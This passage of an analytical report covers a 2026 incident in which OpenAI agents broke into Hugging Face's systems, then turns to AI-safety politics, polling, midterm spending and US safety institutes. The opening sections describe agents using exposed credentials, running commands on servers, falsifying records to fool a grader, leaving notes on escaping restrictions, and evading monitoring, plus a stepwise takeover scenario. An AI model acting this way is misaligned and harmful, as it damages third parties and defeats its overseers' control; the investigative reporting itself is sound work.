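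That search led them to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day agents used flaws in the site's software to run commands on its servers, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, when a large batch of runs ended at once for reasons the outside investigators could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters.

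Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted five days later that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What the investigators reported

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI ran its own investigation with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also let in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days there over three visits. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning.

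The outsiders and OpenAI agree on most of the events but differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the grader. In an automated review of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 mentioned getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check those classifications closely. Safety researchers worry more about an agent that studies how to deceive its grader than about one that copies an answer.

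Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. The agent that had found the exposed credentials later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, saying it would manipulate a person. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands, all apparently small trials. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

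OpenAI also reported on the models' training, which the outsiders had agreed not to study. During one training run, the models had tried more often to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test software, and the training had then rewarded these attempts. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training in teamwork. It had software that could read the models' reasoning and raise an alarm, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

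Staff had earlier chances to stop the activity. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led security responders to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

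The outside investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on seven questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. It had cut off access to the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, so nobody could rerun it under different conditions. The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and warned that it might have made those agents look either more innocent or better coordinated than they were. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wrote that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, and asked for the kind of access that American air accident investigators have.

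### Which warnings the attack bore out

About ten years earlier, OpenAI researchers had described a program that was meant to win a boat race but went round in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly because they earned points. Safety researchers expected more capable systems to do the same sort of thing with worse consequences, and to seek access and resources because those help with almost any goal. The July attack fits both predictions. Of the 100 agents in the automated review, 66 showed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers did not intend.

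The attack did not support the fear that a model would hide a long-term plan against people. When agents wrote about falsifying records, the purpose was to fool an automated grader, and they showed little interest in altering the written reasoning that would have given them away. They also did not resist for long once people acted. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its monitoring flagged them. This is consistent with METR's earlier finding that a company could shut down a large group of rogue agents if it made a serious effort.

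Even specialists had not foreseen the details. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra lists five things she got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. She had not expected the scale of the messaging, the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for other agents, or their work on falsifying records. A prediction consistent with so many surprises must have been fairly loose, and a sceptic can reasonably give it less credit than a precise one.

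But the attack was one of many incidents. Besides Anthropic's four break-ins, METR had documented dozens of smaller ones across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a Reuters report quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, three people said that an OpenAI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July attack.

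### Decisions that cost money

OpenAI's response to the attack is evidence that safety work is more than symbolic compliance, because symbolic work would rarely lead a company to accept expense or delay. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and moved staff to security and alignment. It described the cost and delay as significant but gave no figure.

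The pause is weaker evidence about the influence of safety staff, because by then another company had reported a crime and OpenAI had to consider its customers and lawyers. In June, when the same kind of activity was still private, the test continued. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September despite the pause.

OpenAI's later decisions are harder to explain as damage control. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and tests in which its most capable models could use tools. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company acted on its own results, with no outside victim forcing it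 to. Investors and regulators were watching by then, so caution may also have been good business, but if so, the safety findings still had an effect because they changed what was good business.

OpenAI also changed who can stop a test. When an automated monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, if the 27 June alert had been that severe, the responders could not have let the test continue without showing that the alarm was false.

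### Bad containment or dangerous aims

Critics can accept all of this and still deny that it supports the movement's larger fears. They say OpenAI gave a program hacking tools, told it to hack, set it impossible problems and left a gap in its containment. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, wrote that the agents had not developed malicious intentions and had only operated within an inadequate system of scoring and detection. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face engineer who helped write the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

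Others objected to how the companies and the press told the story. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, Newport collected headlines about rogue agents and cybersecurity nightmares. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, suggested in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that talk of an AI "going rogue" might be meant to confuse people about what the technology can do. OpenAI later reported that its staff had overlooked the problem for weeks, which fits poorly with the theory of a publicity stunt.

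OpenAI's evidence supports the point about containment. The monitoring and safeguards were off, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. A reader on LessWrong concluded that developers should stop using ExploitGym.

But poor containment doesn't rule out dangerous aims as safety researchers usually define them. They have long argued that a system could do great harm without malice if it pursued a goal hard enough and ignored what people wanted. An ordinary program in the same flawed sandbox would not have looked for the flaw, as these agents did. The agents acknowledged in writing that they had no permission, and mostly continued anyway.

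The critics' practical conclusion is stronger than their description of the agents. Better sandboxes, working monitors and solvable tests would have prevented most of the damage, and a company has good reasons to pay for them even if nobody there believes AI could cause human extinction. Much of OpenAI's plan is this kind of engineering. The rest is alignment work in the narrow sense, such as training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Researchers can also test whether that training works.

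### From a hacked server to human extinction

Forecasts are harder to check. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next decade at 10%, according to Reason. No experiment can test that number in advance, and even the outcome after ten years would provide little evidence of whether it was right.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener trusts them equally. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the listener should trust the second forecaster only slightly more, by about 53% to 47%, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%.

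Researchers can make such a forecast more testable by breaking it into steps. Cotra did this after readers asked her to explain her statement that the July attack "feels like" more than halfway to an AI takeover. In her account, agents first set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company. They then weaken the monitoring and draw newer models into the group. The company hands the group more of its work, governments come to depend on the same systems, and eventually the agents are able to seize power.

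Cotra expected the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by roughly the end of February 2027. Investigators can test that by giving agents the opportunity in a controlled setting, as METR's researcher did when he acted as a misbehaving model at Anthropic. If agents in 2027 still can't keep a hidden group running, Cotra will have been wrong about something important. The later steps depend on models nobody has built and on decisions that companies and governments haven't made. No test could show that the true figure was a fifth rather than "more than halfway", because the claim has no unit of measurement.

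The July attack should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the likelihood of the early steps a good deal, and of extinction much less. A safety organisation that cites the attack as if it confirmed a forecast of extinction is using the credibility of its measurements to support a claim they didn't test, and critics are right to object. People who say that AI will never escape human control can't test their claim either. A government has to choose a policy before anyone can settle the question, as with many rare disasters, but engineers assessing a reactor at least have failure records for pumps and valves.

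### Whether the movement makes AI more closed

In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason on 22 September 2026, Matthew Petti argues that even if the danger is real, the remedy could make it worse. He thinks the companies and the people who warn of doom share an almost religious belief that a superintelligence will soon replace humanity, and that this belief leads them to keep the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". A ban on uncontrolled research, he argues, would take away the public's means of understanding AI and of defending itself against harmful uses. He adds that the same beliefs have led to design choices that make AI harder to control.

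Petti's main evidence is *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by Kokotajlo and other forecasters. Even in the happier one, the US government forces the AI laboratories to consolidate under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government. The authors have said that they don't endorse many of the choices in that scenario, so it is poor evidence of what they want, though better evidence of what they find plausible. Readers may still worry that people who can imagine avoiding disaster only through centralised control will end up recommending it.

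The Hugging Face attack supports half of Petti's complaint. The public knows only what OpenAI chose to release about the main model, and OpenAI let the outside investigators publish no more than 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI said most of these restrictions were meant to protect its intellectual property, and rivalry between companies would explain them even if nobody feared superintelligence. Most of the people pressing for more disclosure came from the safety movement. Wijk and colleagues got more data from OpenAI by pointing out gaps in their own drafts, and METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

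Petti's argument about concentration is harder to answer. Apart from the cost of audits, which The Dossier had already raised, a rule against publishing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) would mean that outsiders needed the owner's permission to study the model. Publishing the weights would let anyone repeat OpenAI's tests, but it would also give the model to people who wanted to use it for an attack, and nobody could recall the copies afterwards. Safety researchers disagree about when the benefit of outside testing outweighs the danger of an attack, and Petti is right that some of them treat the loss of openness as minor.

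### Complaints from inside the field

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a related criticism in July 2024. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, favours applicants who share its concerns, recruits students, and tries to keep some research secret. He thought it was more power-seeking than most advocacy groups because its members think in terms of consequences, feel unusual urgency and focus on elites.

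Ngo's second claim was that the world defends itself against groups that seek power. Outsiders can't see motives, so they judge by behaviour, and well-meant efforts provoke the same resistance as selfish ones. He said the results included the attacks on billionaire funding and the rise of a movement for fast, open AI. He proposed that the community work harder on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public, and care more about whether decision-makers are competent than whether they already share its fears.

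Ngo's argument explains the hostility without accusing anyone of bad faith, and it comes closer to a theory of mandate expansion than most of the critics' own arguments do. One reply is that nobody can change policy without some power, which Ngo granted. Another is that the companies building AI are seeking far more power. That is true, but it doesn't solve the problem he describes if the public sees the safety community and the companies as one network.

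Ngo later argued that the left wing of AI safety paid too little attention to concentrated power. Left-leaning readers replied that distrust of a few rich technology companies was already widespread on their side, and might win allies among people who were not interested in extinction risk. Ngo agreed about corporate power but answered that political insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. The government insiders he talked to tended to see AI risk as a danger of anarchy, and he saw this as a sign that other insiders would do the same once they took the risk seriously.

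Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, made the more practical complaint in 2026 that a well-funded community had failed to produce standards a company could use. This is a problem for the testability reply, because people who can measure what a model does should eventually be able to tell a developer which results require it to stop.

METR's work partly answers the comparison. On 28 July it published a list of questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving agent should cover. The next day it agreed terms with OpenAI, and six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face inquiry closely matched ones on the list. So at least one standard was ready when a company needed it, though OpenAI left out the questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Outsiders also aren't to blame for everything a company lacks. Nonprofits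 could not have written detailed shutdown rules for internal tests they had never seen, and OpenAI already had monitoring software that it had not switched on. But OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule itself after the attack, and such a simple rule did not need years of research.

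## Who uses the comparison, and who on the right and left rejects it

Ngo had predicted that the safety community's pursuit of influence would provoke resistance, and the biggest wave came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon announced his resignation in a post on 8 September, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, of "gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). The post had 173 million views by late September. Within days Amodei and other chief executives were calling for slower development, and the Democratic leaders in both houses of Congress wanted urgent action.

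### From Coxon to "globalists"

Some right-wing writers suspected that the resignation was part of a campaign. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* gives a sympathetic account of how the suspicion grew. Bass traced money to nonprofits such as METR, other posters traced more of it, and they kept finding connections to effective altruism. On 16 September the New York Post, which had been reporting on METR's connections to Anthropic, advertised a cover story about the "super-woke globalists" whom Amodei wanted to trust with AI. Townhall (2026), a conservative site, described them as "woke adherents tied to a globalist left-wing movement". Its evidence was the personal ties and shared donors that the Post had reported, which don't show that politics affects how METR tests a model.

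Officials also took up the label. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticizing the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, calling its ideology "dangerous". Trump wrote that AI's supposed risks to humanity were a "hoax" and that people who wanted a slowdown were "treasonists", according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*.

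The officials had some basis for calling the movement left-wing, since 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey leaned left. They also had reasons to attack it unrelated to its members' politics. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and thought a slowdown might cause a crash in the stock market, which AI shares had lifted.

These attacks concern who the safety people are and who pays them. They have almost nothing to do with offices, mandates or paperwork, which are most of what makes the DEI comparison interesting. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, had compared DEI and AI safety two years earlier in *Progressive “Groups”, AI, and Diminishing Returns*, but to predict public opinion. The essay described how companies had suddenly gone from calling merit-based hiring racist to practising it. It predicted that AI safety would soon face the same kind of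 "preference cascade", in which people abandon a position within weeks and pretend they never held it, because larger models had stopped bringing large improvements. Models went on improving, and in September 2026 a cascade happened in AI safety's favour instead.

### Johnston's 10,000 posts

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. Versions of all nine had been around for a long time, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

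Johnston concluded that much of the criticism came from, or spread through, an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the AI industry and the White House. They included Andreessen's venture capital firm, the All-In podcast, Chau's Alliance for the Future, and Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) partly funded by Andreessen's firm. He also found many posts by people with no known industry ties, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger. A few were on the left and dismissed the fears as hype.

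Johnston's method can't support his stronger suggestion of a coordinated campaign. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample doesn't show how much of all criticism of AI safety came from people with industry ties. One would also expect a sudden rise in posts if critics were reacting separately to a resignation that millions of people had read about. And he didn't run the same count on the accounts that spread Coxon's warning, which might have shown a similar cluster of connected people.

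Johnston isn't neutral either. He founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and he had looked for this pattern before. In January's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, he pointed to suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China. His list of accounts may still be right, but someone with no stake in the argument should repeat the work.

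The other side has produced a study with much the same weakness. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* examined an open letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of AI laboratories asked the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits helped organise the letter. The Review linked one of their leaders to effective altruism through a 2016 conference talk and an account on the movement's online forum, and concluded that the push for a slowdown was premeditated. The groups do know one another and were ready to use the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents carried out that attack without their help.

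Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were promoting the warnings and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion, but argued that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". If he is right, knowing who funds each side can't settle whether AI could escape human control. One side claims that it could and the other denies it, so one of them must be right, even though both have rich backers who stand to gain. The liberal site Talking Points Memo made a similar point in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, which calls the popular forms of effective altruism and related movements absurd. The article admits that their prominence among people who fear AI is a reason to hesitate, but refuses to conclude from this that AI is safe.

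### Conservatives who want rules

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants to regulate AI without taking a position on whether it could cause human extinction. At a hearing on 30 September, he said he didn't know whether the executives' warnings were accurate. He was more interested in who would pay if an AI agent crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. He said that "at the end of the day, they're a product," and that a company that makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

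Hawley's bill would make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes but failed to build reasonable safeguards. He rejected proposals to let the companies help write their own regulations or collaborate without fear of antitrust law, so he shares Sacks's suspicion that Anthropic and its rivals would use safety rules for their own benefit. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had also been pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their joint AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

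A liability law could still lead to a safety bureaucracy, even though it doesn't tell a company to appoint anyone or file anything. "Reckless" and "reasonable" are vague words, and AI companies might respond to them as employers did to civil rights law, by hiring specialists and writing policies.

Populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry more broadly about lost jobs, children's safety, the political power of technology companies, and threats to traditional and religious values. On 15 September Bannon spoke in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference of people alarmed by AI, where the socialist senator Bernie Sanders also appeared. Both attacked technology "oligarchs". Bannon called for slower development and a national regulator. To counter the tech right's main argument, that any delay lets China win, he proposed cutting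 China off from American AI altogether. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Religious conservatives have objections that don't depend on the politics of California nonprofits. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump that America should develop AI quickly to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but should not build smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their warning is close to what Yudkowsky has been saying for years. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, published in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) called the need for a political response to AI increasingly urgent.

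Critics answer that some of this conservative opposition is manufactured. The Dossier reported in March that effective altruists in San Francisco had conceived and funded Humans First, an "America First" group that protests against data centres, and had chosen conservatives to represent it publicly. Virginia Heffernan, a columnist at The New Republic, replied that activists had helped to start the group and then handed it over, which she considered ordinary coalition-building. Conservatives who joined Humans First had a right to know who funded it. But the Dossier accepts, in *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, that "plenty of conservative AI skepticism is entirely genuine", and traces it to long-standing worries about transhumanism, the wish to use technology to surpass human nature.

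These conservatives haven't won over their party's leaders. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned in September that hasty regulation would make the US lose the race with China, and said AI labs should "self-police".

### The White House accord

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits".

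The first layer is technical. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team must then check that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

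This is nearly everything that critics on the right had described as a bureaucracy. The text includes the internal watchdog Musk mocked in February, and Musk's own company signed it. It also includes the outside evaluators whom the New York Post ridiculed two weeks earlier, and the word "alignment", which amuse had called the moral rule of a tiny minority. Whatever the administration thinks of effective altruists, it doesn't seem to regard safety teams, auditors and oversight committees as left-wing in themselves.

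Critics who object to compulsion can consistently support the accord because it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Speaker Johnson had asked for self-policing, and the companies agreed to it. But the signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A critic who accepts the accord can't easily object that the same structure in a statute resembles a DEI office. They would have to object to the cost or to who does the auditing.

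The accord also has the features that Edelman says lead organisations to comply for show. Its central promise is that models should behave "as intended", which each company can interpret for itself. It prescribes procedures, but nobody can punish a company for ignoring them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. California's SB 53, by contrast, carries penalties of up to $1 million.

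On 3 December the administration met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and that by 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards and their board committees would have met. These deadlines can be used to check whether a company has created the offices, but not whether anyone in them could stop a release.

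### The left's complaint

In a November 2023 essay in Tech Policy Press, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned of bureaucracy under the banner of "safe AI". His main evidence was a piece of civil rights history from *The First Civil Right*, in which the political scientist Naomi Murakawa examines President Truman's promise that Black Americans had a right to safety from white mobs. Truman's administration defined the threat as "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this made police violence seem legitimate as long as officers followed procedure, and that reformers ended up modernising police departments instead of limiting what the police could do.

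Chen feared that AI policy would go the same way. Companies profit from collecting people's data and weakening workers' bargaining power. If activists accept "safety" as their goal, they may end up with the right to demand audits, evaluations and risk reports, while the companies continue the business that did the harm. Chen thought the word "safety" would narrow what activists could ask for, though he did not oppose making AI safer and praised people who work on privacy and bias.

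The accord gives him some support. It names cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorised access, and its four layers include nothing on discrimination, wages or surveillance at work. But these omissions are weak evidence that safety displaced those subjects, because an administration that had ordered agencies to avoid "woke AI" was never likely to include them. Colorado passed its law on discrimination by AI six months after Chen's essay, when talk of AI safety was already common, so work on safety and work on discrimination can advance together.

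Chen and The Dossier both expect rules on AI to produce standards, reports and auditors that large companies can accept, but they disagree about who loses. The Dossier argues that start-ups and conservatives do, because incumbents get protection from competition and progressives get influence over what AI may say. Chen thinks the losers are workers and the people whose data the companies take. The disagreement repeats the one over diversity offices, which Hanania saw as an ideology imposed on business and Edelman saw as a way for employers to protect themselves. It also leads to opposite remedies, since a conservative who accepts The Dossier's account will want fewer rules, while Chen wants rules that apply to the companies' business model.

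Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government, questions safety advocates' seriousness rather than their methods. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026), he argues that people in a real emergency stop asking for precise remedies. Patients accept chemotherapy although it destroys healthy cells, and Russia burned its own crops to starve Napoleon's army. He concludes that advocates who believe humanity may die should accept policies they would otherwise oppose. This is a fair challenge to anyone who predicts extinction and then asks only for better reporting. But it shows less about sincerity than he suggests, because a person can believe in an emergency and still think a drastic remedy would fail or lose the support that a modest one needs.

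Other writers on the left come close to Andreessen's view of motives. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. They ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. Townhall also favored relying on existing laws in a piece published soon after, arguing that fraud and price fixing remain illegal when a company commits them with AI.

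### What voters of each party want

Politicians are much more divided than voters. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that about four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, but his figures match a Gallup survey from spring 2025, so they may predate the events of September. He also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

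In a September poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Large majorities in both parties in the Blue Rose poll wanted immediate government action, even after the pollsters reminded them of competition with China. This suggests that most Republican voters don't see AI safety as a left-wing cause in the way that DEI became one.

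They may not care much about it, though. In the same Blue Rose research, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance, roughly level with crime. In a November exit poll that seems to contradict this, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*), but the question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills. Voting against a data centre doesn't mean endorsing METR, and majority support for "safety rules" doesn't show which rules people have in mind.

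### Money in the midterms

Two networks did most of the election spending on AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its main donors include Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First wants stricter ones, and much of its money comes from Anthropic and Amodei. The table gives their totals, taken from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published just after the November vote.

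| Network | Spending | Candidates for Congress backed | Elected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races uncalled |

The safety side therefore outspent its main opponent, which weakens the view that underfunded researchers are facing a rich industry. But Anthropic is part of that industry, so the contest was partly between AI companies that wanted different rules. Both networks spent little compared with technology donors as a whole. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, though not mainly because of AI.

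The networks spent most heavily in the primaries. In the largest contest, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future's victory mobilised safety advocates and angered OpenAI's staff, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis quoted in HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

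Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many of them held safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of its influence. In its biggest gamble, it and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost to a Democrat (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Democrats won almost everywhere, with at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and several Republicans whom Public First's affiliate supported lost too, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The losing candidates' party probably mattered more than their views on AI.

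Winning candidates didn't always adopt their backers' views. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Public First's list of winners gives the critics a better argument than the New York Post's cover did. It includes Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of law that Ball called a DEI bureaucracy. Researchers can keep catastrophic risk separate from discrimination, but a group that needs votes in Congress has a reason to support people who work on either. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whose bill would have the government evaluate AI systems for nuclear risks.

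## Whether AI safety bodies have expanded their mandates

Maloy's bill would add one more danger to those the federal government tests AI for. Critics predict that a body set up for such testing will expand into other work. If they are right, official documents should show that tasks were added at the staff's request, budgets rose and the work shifted towards milder harms.

Enough documents now exist to check for expansion in the American and British AI safety institutes, in Anthropic's main safety policy, and in the list of dangers in a report that governments commission from scientists. The critics' theory is about safety bodies that seek wider mandates for themselves, so it matters who made each change. A body can also have more work under the same mandate because the activity it oversees has grown, or a government can widen its mandate whether or not its staff want that.

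### An American institute with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. Its mandate was broad from the start, ranging, in Albergotti's description, from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Much of that range came from Biden's executive order, which officials wrote before the institute had any staff. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in its first year. In August 2024, the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

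Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. *The Office With No Veto*, published in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, notes that the job then stayed vacant for more than a year.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists six tasks, which do not include work on privacy or workforce skills. CAISI would help write voluntary standards, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and work with defence and intelligence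 agencies on testing methods. It would also compare American systems with foreign ones, look for back doors in adversaries' models, and oppose foreign regulation that Washington considered burdensome.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. The testing did continue, as MacKenzie expected, but its purpose changed in the way Carvao described. Lutnick made these changes, and staff who wanted a larger safety bureaucracy probably would not have asked for the job of fighting regulation abroad.

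### After Mythos

CAISI's testing became much more important in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given about 50 companies a preview of its Mythos model, which was so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that the government considered it a danger to national security. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, while the National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

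On 5 May NIST announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that evaluators can examine models before and after release, often in versions with reduced safeguards, and can work in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased.

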